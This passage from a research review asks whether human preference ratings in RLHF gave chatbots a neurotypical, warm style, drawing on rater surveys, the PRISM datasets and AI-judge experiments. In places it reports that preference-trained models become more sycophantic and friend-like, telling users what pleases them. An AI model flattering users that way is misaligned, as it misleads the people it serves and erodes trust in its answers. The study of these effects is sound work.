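
People make the same mistake as the software. In 2023 a fellow researcher accused Rua Williams, an autistic assistant professor at Purdue University, of being an AI bot because an email lacked "warmth" (*Purdue professor accused of being AI bot for lacking ‘warmth’*, 2023). Williams recalled that other children used to mock them for speaking robotically. When Williams posted the exchange online, others replied that people call them robotic or unemotional too, according to The Daily Dot. Chambers and Kelley cite an autistic student whose professor falsely accused her of using AI. She thought her "formulaic" writing might resemble a chatbot's.

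Williams's accuser apparently expected an AI to be cold. People were comparing autistic people to robots long before ChatGPT, so the comparison may be based more on robots in fiction than on how chatbots write.

People with a very different writing style attract the same suspicion. Jenny Campbell, who is deaf, answered a question about mental health on Reddit by affirming the person, working through the problem and ending with another affirmation. Someone replied that an AI had written it. WHYY found that she had defended herself against such accusations about a dozen times in five months. The accusers seldom gave reasons, and Campbell thinks they were reacting to how well she writes. She has since stopped using em dashes and started adding deliberate mistakes. If her affirmations prompted the first accusation, then too much warmth, like too little, can make a writer seem artificial.

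Formal writing can also make readers suspect AI. Karnaukh, in *Your Text Looks Like from GPT*, studied online accounts by academics whose work readers had mistaken for AI output, and attributes the confusion to the similarity between conventional academic prose and language model output. *Writing by neurodivergent and ESL writers often mislabeled AI-generated* (2026) summarises a magazine article by Emma Alpern, who sees an overlap between the "AI accent" and "a neurodivergent affect". Alpern also discusses people who learned formal, unemotional English as a second language. Briefly's summary of the article, *The People Getting Falsely Accused of Using AI to Write*, describes another person who has a stutter and writes long, carefully researched posts. Many of these people write precisely and formally, but only some of them are autistic.

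Readers also disagree about what counts as a sign of AI. Velasquez and Teston (2026), in *It's Giving AI*, asked 76 people at universities to decide whether people or AI had written summaries of research papers. Some took following the conventions of such summaries closely as a sign of AI, while others took it as a sign of a student. Participants agreed more about personality, describing the writing they attributed to AI as distant or "soulless" and never as natural. However, some of the writing they attributed to AI was by people.

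None of these reports compares how often people accuse autistic and non-autistic writers, so they can't show that readers are biased against autistic writing. They do show that some people take a lack of warmth as a sign that the writer is a machine. In the norms account, a rater instead takes it as a sign of irritation or carelessness. Raters already know they are reading a machine's answers, but those used to cheerful chatbots may wonder what has gone wrong when one is direct.

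### Whether ratings made chatbots neurotypical

Even if chatbots sound neurotypical, raters may not be the cause. One Reddit user in the study by Carik and colleagues blamed the internet text that models first learn from, because neurotypical people wrote most of it. The sample answers that engineers train models on before collecting ratings could also set the tone. Ibrahim and colleagues made models warmer by training them on rewritten conversations, without asking anyone to choose between answers. A company can also request a tone in the instructions it gives the finished model.

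To separate these causes, researchers would need to compare versions of one model from before and after each stage of training. A version trained only to continue text may not answer questions unless researchers first show it a few sample exchanges, which would influence its tone. The most useful comparison is therefore between the version trained on sample answers and the version after RLHF, since both can hold a conversation but only the second has been trained on preferences. Researchers could count courtesies, displays of feeling, literal misunderstandings and unnecessary explanations separately, because RLHF might increase some and reduce others.

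The earlier formula for RLHF can also be used in reverse, to estimate how strong a preference would explain a change in style:

reward gap = β × log(new odds / old odds)

Suppose a model opens with reassurance in 10% of its answers before RLHF and 50% afterwards. The odds have risen ninefold, from 1:9 to 1:1. Multiplying the natural logarithm of 9, about 2.2, by a penalty strength β of 0.1 gives a reward gap of 0.22. That gap corresponds to raters choosing the reassuring answer about 55 times in 100, if training ran to completion and the reward model accurately reflected the raters' choices.

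Sharma et al. and Wen et al. compared models before and after preference training, focusing on sycophancy and persuasiveness. Their results show that this training can change when a model agrees and how it argues, but not that it produces the full set of neurotypical manners.

In the preference datasets that Cheng and colleagues examined, the preferred answers were slightly less warm than the rejected ones. Differences in quality may explain that result, but it still makes it risky to assume that a chatbot is cheerful because raters rewarded cheerfulness.

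Another possible test is to compare a model's written reasoning with its final answer. Many current models reason in writing before they answer. If raters see only the answer, their preferences should affect it more directly than the reasoning. If a model writes "Sample too small. Tell the user no" in its reasoning but begins its answer with "It's great that you're checking this!", the courtesy could come from the ratings.

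But even very tactful people leave greetings and reassurance out of notes to themselves, so plain reasoning would not show that the model had a direct style before raters changed it. Researchers would need to track both the reasoning and the answers through training. If both were equally plain at first and only the answers gained courtesies during RLHF, the ratings would be a likely cause. If the answers were already more courteous than the reasoning before RLHF, that difference would have come from somewhere else.

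## Who does the rating and how the votes are combined

If ratings have shaped how chatbots sound, it matters who the raters were. A style that suits most people can work poorly for a minority, and developers will notice this only if the raters include that minority and their votes can be identified in the data.

### Who the raters are

Small groups of people rated the early chat models. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), the Anthropic paper behind the HH-RLHF dataset, describes a core of about 30 workers who regularly received the high-priority tasks. Roughly half came from the freelancing site Upwork and the rest from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. The Mechanical Turk workers usually supplied 80% to 85% of this group's comparisons. OpenAI hired and trained its own labellers for an early project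 on summaries. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports that they were more likely to be White and American.

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, compared the raters in several such projects with their own 1,500.

| Project | People surveyed | Where they lived | With a degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summaries (2020) | 21 | 60% US | 85% |
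| OpenAI, InstructGPT (2022) | 19 | 22% Philippines, 22% Bangladesh, 17% US | 89% |
| Anthropic, HH-RLHF (2022) | 28 | 100% US | 71% |
| DeepMind (2022) | 533 | 100% UK | 100% |
| PRISM (2024) | 1,500 | 26% US, 23% UK | 59% |

If two people in 100 are autistic, a random group of 30 raters has about a 55% chance of including no autistic people (0.98^30). At the same rate, PRISM would include about 30 autistic people. Online piecework may attract a higher or lower share of autistic people, but the surveys don't show which.

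PRISM's survey covered age, gender, employment, marital status, education, ethnicity, religion, English proficiency, and country of birth and residence. It had no question about neurotype or disability. Raters also described their values in their own words, and a few may have mentioned being autistic, but such mentions would be too haphazard for a comparison.

No known study has used two other large datasets, Community Alignment and NVIDIA's HelpSteer2, to compare raters by neurotype. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) balanced Community Alignment's raters on age, gender and ethnicity in each of five countries, but this would not guarantee a useful number of autistic raters.

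Some safety projects have asked about disability, but in categories too broad to identify autistic people. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Anthropic surveyed people it had paid to provoke harmful answers. One of the 115 who replied reported a "cognitive difficulty", a term many autistic people would not apply to themselves. Google's *LaMDA* (2022) grouped cognitive difficulties and learning challenges with blindness, deafness and other conditions, and 12% of the volunteers who talked to the model chose that category. In *STAR* (2024), which also studied attempts to provoke harm, only 45.7% of participants reported no disability. Paid raters may therefore differ from the general population in ways that a survey of age and gender would miss.

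Recruitment can also exclude people with minority tastes. If a company hires only raters whose choices match its researchers', someone who consistently prefers direct answers may never be hired. Coyne contrasts OpenAI with Anthropic, which did not filter workers by agreement and chose them mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations.

Raters' instructions also differ. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: Whose Culture, Whose Values, Whose Perspectives?* (2024) reprints instructions for labellers to rate each answer from 1 to 7 and flag violent or sexual content. PRISM gave its raters no guidance on what makes an answer good. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive. Both can apply their own meaning consistently and still disagree about the student's survey. If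 autistic raters more often took the word to mean informative, their votes would differ from other raters' votes because of the instructions, even if nobody had misread either answer.

### Why raters disagree

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2025) examined two datasets that keep each rater's vote. In MultiPref, four people compared each of 10,000 pairs of answers. In HelpSteer2, three to five people scored both answers in each of 12,000 pairs on a scale of 1 to 5. In 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, the raters disagreed about which answer was better and at least one of them expressed more than a slight preference.

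The researchers read samples of the disputed pairs and judged what caused each dispute, often finding more than one cause. Length was the most common, at 38% in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Layout was a cause in 20% and 32% respectively, an ambiguous request in 20% and 22%, and errors in 14% and 24%. Style control, the adjustment used on Chatbot Arena votes, estimates one weight for length across all voters, but people evidently differ in how much detail they want.

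The researchers list ten causes of disagreement between raters, and tone is not among them. If some raters needed warmth and others disliked it, tone should have appeared on the list, so its absence is slight evidence against the idea that tone divides raters. But the researchers inferred the causes from the text without asking the raters, so they may have attributed a disagreement to length when it was about a few friendly sentences. If nearly all the raters shared neurotypical norms, they would also have had little reason to disagree about warmth.

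Developers usually discard much of this disagreement. The original release of HelpSteer2 left out pairs of answers on which raters strongly disagreed, and engineers usually train reward models on the majority's choice. The resulting model predicts a clear winner even when raters were split. In one model that Zhang and colleagues trained on HelpSteer2 scores, the gap between the two answers' scores was 1.57 points when raters agreed and 1.34 points when some raters strongly preferred one answer and some the other. Training on every individual vote did not solve the problem.

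### Ratings that change from one occasion to the next

Individual raters are also inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM for people who had scored nearly identical exchanges more than once. In about a fifth of the 683 pairs they found, the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One rater gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to the same exchange, in which the user wrote "Hello" and the model offered to help.

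The researchers then classified 44 cases in which the prompt, answer and model were identical but the scores were at least 15 points apart. They attributed 25 to raters having no real preference and 14 to raters forming one while rating, based on whatever they happened to notice. The cases were chosen because their scores were inconsistent, so they don't imply that most ratings reflect no real preference. PRISM's raters also scored up to four answers side by side at the start of a conversation, so the same greeting might look poor beside a livelier one and excellent beside a broken one.

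*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 of the same raters after two years. They talked to four models, then ranked and scored them. The two methods agreed on a person's favourite model only 69% of the time, even in the same sitting. Yet 92% of participants agreed that the description of good AI behaviour they had written in 2023 still reflected their preferences. People's general wishes seem steadier than their individual scores.

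Unstable votes neither create a systematic bias nor rule one out. In the example of the two answers about the student's survey, the warm one wins 73 votes in 100 and the reward model learns a gap of about 1. If a third of the votes became random, the warm answer would win about 65% and the gap would shrink to 0.63. Random votes therefore make a real preference look smaller, but it can still be detected with enough votes.

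Preferences that raters make up on the spot are a more serious problem for the norms account. If raters with no view use friendliness as a shortcut, the warm answer could win repeatedly, as the norms account predicts, even if no one held a norm against directness. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) suggests that raters under sustained strain may favour answers that validate people. That would be another cause unrelated to neurotype, but it is still a hypothesis.

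Inconsistent voting could create a false difference between groups. Suppose autistic and non-autistic raters like the warm answer equally, but a third of one group's votes are random. That group would appear to care less about warmth, with a gap of 0.63 instead of 1. The risk may be small, because in PluriHarms, a dataset of judgements about harm, Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic and psychological traits barely predicted which raters were inconsistent. A study of neurotype could check whether one group is less consistent by showing every rater some pairs twice.

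### How pooling hides a minority

Even stable, sincere votes can mislead when engineers combine them. Suppose that for 90% of raters the warm answer is better by 1 on the reward scale, and for the other 10% the direct answer is better by 10, perhaps because the courtesies make the warm one hard to follow. The direct answer is then slightly better on average:

0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.1

By the Bradley–Terry formula, raters in the majority choose the warm answer 73.1% of the time, and those in the minority almost never do. The warm answer's share of all votes is

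0.9 × 0.731 + 0.1 × 0.00005 ≈ 0.658

A reward model trained without group labels learns a gap of log(0.658 / 0.342), or about 0.65, in favour of the warm answer. The strength of the minority's preference hardly affects this result. If the direct answer were better for them by only 3, the warm answer's share would be 66.3% instead of 65.8%. Training can then amplify the majority's preference. With a penalty strength of 0.1, the earlier formula for RLHF implies that a model that gave each answer half the time before training would give the warm one more than 99% of the time afterwards.

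The example assumes that one person's 10 can be compared with another's 1, but the PRISM researchers acknowledge that scores are hard to compare between people. The example shows that a large loss could go unnoticed, but nobody has measured how much autistic users lose when an answer has more courtesies than they want.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2024) call an unrecorded difference like this hidden context. They proved that standard reward modelling combines such groups' preferences in the same way as the Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option one point for every other option a voter ranks below it. With two answers, the one with more votes wins, but with three, a compromise can beat the majority's favourite.

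Suppose raters also see a brief answer with one friendly sentence. Sixty raters rank the warm answer first, the brief one second and the direct one last. The other forty rank the brief answer first, the direct one second and the warm one last. The warm answer gets 120 points, the brief one 140 and the direct one 40. The brief answer wins even though 60 of the 100 raters prefer the warm one.

The outcome depends on which answers raters see. For Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people and found that the values they wanted in an answer varied far more than the values in answers from 21 models. When a model wrote four answers independently, at least one reflected traditional values in only 15% of cases on average. Asking it for four answers with diverse values raised this to 60%. The study concerned values such as religion and individual autonomy, but the same problem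 applies to tone, because a rater who sees four cheerful answers can't vote for a direct one. A developer could similarly ask for answers that differ in directness.

### Training on each person's votes

A reward model can predict a range of rewards instead of a single number. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues found that, given one pair of answers that raters disagreed about and one that they agreed on, models of this kind were 16 percentage points more likely than a standard model to identify the disputed pair. A developer could use such a model to find answers that people disagree about, but not to learn which users want the direct version.

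Personalised training is meant to learn that from each person's votes. In PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues trained two versions of a small Llama model on everyone's pooled PRISM ratings. The second version also learned a short numerical profile of each rater. Each profile blends components that all raters share, so people who vote alike can get similar answers without anyone labelling them as a group. The returning participants compared these two models with the original Llama model and with a version that received a written description of the user, without knowing which was which.

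On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the personalised model 5.8 points above the original and the pooled model 4.3 points above it, so individual profiles added only about 1.5 points. The version with a written description scored lower than the original, largely because its answers were shorter.

A small average gain could still mean a large gain for a few people. If the profiles helped one person in ten by 15 points and made no difference to anyone else, the average would also rise by 1.5 points. PRISM did not record neurotype, so the results don't show whether autistic participants gained more than others. The method also needs a history of ratings. Someone without one gets a generic profile that reflects common tastes, so a new user who wants direct answers would start with the majority's style.

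Models trained on votes also learn whatever raters reward in the moment. On 10-point scales scored by an AI grader, the two trained models were 0.50 points more sycophantic than the others and 0.63 points more inclined to behave like a friend. Participants gave higher ratings to answers with more of either trait, even after adjustment for length, although specific, concrete content mattered more. This seems to conflict with Cheng and colleagues' finding that the preferred answers in PRISM sounded slightly less human and less warm. However, Cheng and colleagues scored only the first 300 characters of each answer, while the PRISM-X grader scored behaviour such as claiming shared experiences, so the two studies may have measured different things.

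Developers could also train a separate reward model for autistic users or give autistic raters' votes more weight. For their Reddit sentences, Rizvi and colleagues used labels that gave more weight to annotators who were autistic or had accepting attitudes towards autism. In the earlier example, separate models would recover both preferences, +1 for the majority and −10 for the minority. But a group-level model can hide disagreement within the group. When Rizvi and colleagues asked two autistic adults whether each of 100 randomly chosen sentences was prejudiced against autistic people, the two disagreed on 52.

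Users may not want a company to work out their neurotype either. Participants in PRISM-X found personalisation much more acceptable when it relied on preferences they had stated or answers they had rated (74 out of 100) than when it relied on inferences about them (53). They were especially wary of systems that use psychological characteristics. Asking people how direct they want answers to be would avoid both guessing their neurotype and assuming that all autistic people want the same style.

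### AI judges

AI judges could in principle stand in for raters a company has not recruited, but they are better at imitating the average rater than a particular one. For PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o play each participant, using the person's demographic details and own descriptions of their values and preferences. Its combined rankings matched people's overall ratings of the four models almost perfectly. But when it read a participant's actual conversations, it picked that person's favourite model only 40% of the time, compared with 25% by guessing. Participants' own scores matched their rankings 69% of the time.

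The experiment by Haroon and colleagues, described earlier, is the only direct evidence on how an AI judge treats literal and blunt speakers. GPT-4o judged each of the experiment's 300 dialogues under four sets of instructions, giving 1,200 verdicts. The table shows how often the verdict was that only the literal or blunt speaker needed to improve.

| Added to the prompt | Indirect requests | Figures of speech | Blunt remarks |
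|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% | 76% | 77% |
| One speaker is autistic | 46% | 44% | 70% |
| Take a neurodiversity-informed stance | 37% | 9% | 60% |
| Both | 12% | 1% | 53% |

With nothing added to the prompt, GPT-4o faulted the direct speaker in 74% of the dialogues. It did so in about 46% of all 1,200 verdicts, so any prejudice depended heavily on the prompt. Mentioning autism reduced its criticism of literal replies, much as disclosure tends to make human raters more lenient. Its criticism of blunt remarks fell slightly, but the drop was not statistically significant.

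GPT-4o sometimes used the label against the direct speaker, arguing, for instance, that the other speaker might be the autistic one and therefore need more detail. Labels can also do harm in other tasks. Haroon and colleagues cite an audit in which language models gave lower scores to CVs that mentioned autism-related achievements such as scholarships and leadership awards.

GPT-4o accepted some blunt replies and objected to others. It accepted a speaker who turned down a trip to the beach with "I don't enjoy sand and the ocean", but objected to one who told someone hoping to learn chess that most people lose interest fast. Many people would draw the same line between stating one's own tastes and discouraging someone else. GPT-4o was judging conversations between people, and it might be more tolerant of a direct answer from a chatbot, especially if its instructions concerned accuracy.

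Research suggests that AI judges that do compare chatbots' answers could favour the majority's style in other ways. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues found that AI judges consistently picked a winner even when people disagreed, and marked models down for asking what an unclear request meant. De Marchena and colleagues reported that many autistic people consider such questions polite. An AI judge could therefore penalise a model for following this norm, whatever its tone.

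AI judges may also prefer answers that resemble their own. Gupta and Buryi cite evidence of this, which is partly why they used two judges and checked how well the judges agreed. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* warns that a judge's habits could enter the preference labels and pass to the next model. For example, a model trained on a cheerful judge's labels might become cheerful too, even if no human rater had asked for that.

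Other evidence is more favourable to AI judges. In *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested six AI judges on answers altered to include one of 11 kinds of bias. The judges generally gave the altered answers lower scores than the clean ones. Judges that are not swayed by these biases might also learn to ignore tone, but that needs a separate test.

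Haroon and colleagues tested only the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and searches up to December 2026 found no repeat with a newer model. Other recent studies of autism and language models used different tasks. *Exploring Implicit Perspectives on Autism in Large Language Models Through Multi-Agent Simulations*, for example, had GPT-4o-mini play autistic and non-autistic characters working together. It is therefore unknown whether current AI judges still fault direct speakers.

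The experiment would be easy to repeat, since Haroon and colleagues released their dialogues and prompts and each model would have to give only 1,200 short verdicts. A better version would pair every direct reply with a polite one that has the same content. For example, "Yes, I checked" and the friendlier "Yes, I did check, thanks for asking!" both leave out whether any tickets remain. If a judge faulted only the first, missing information could not explain the difference.
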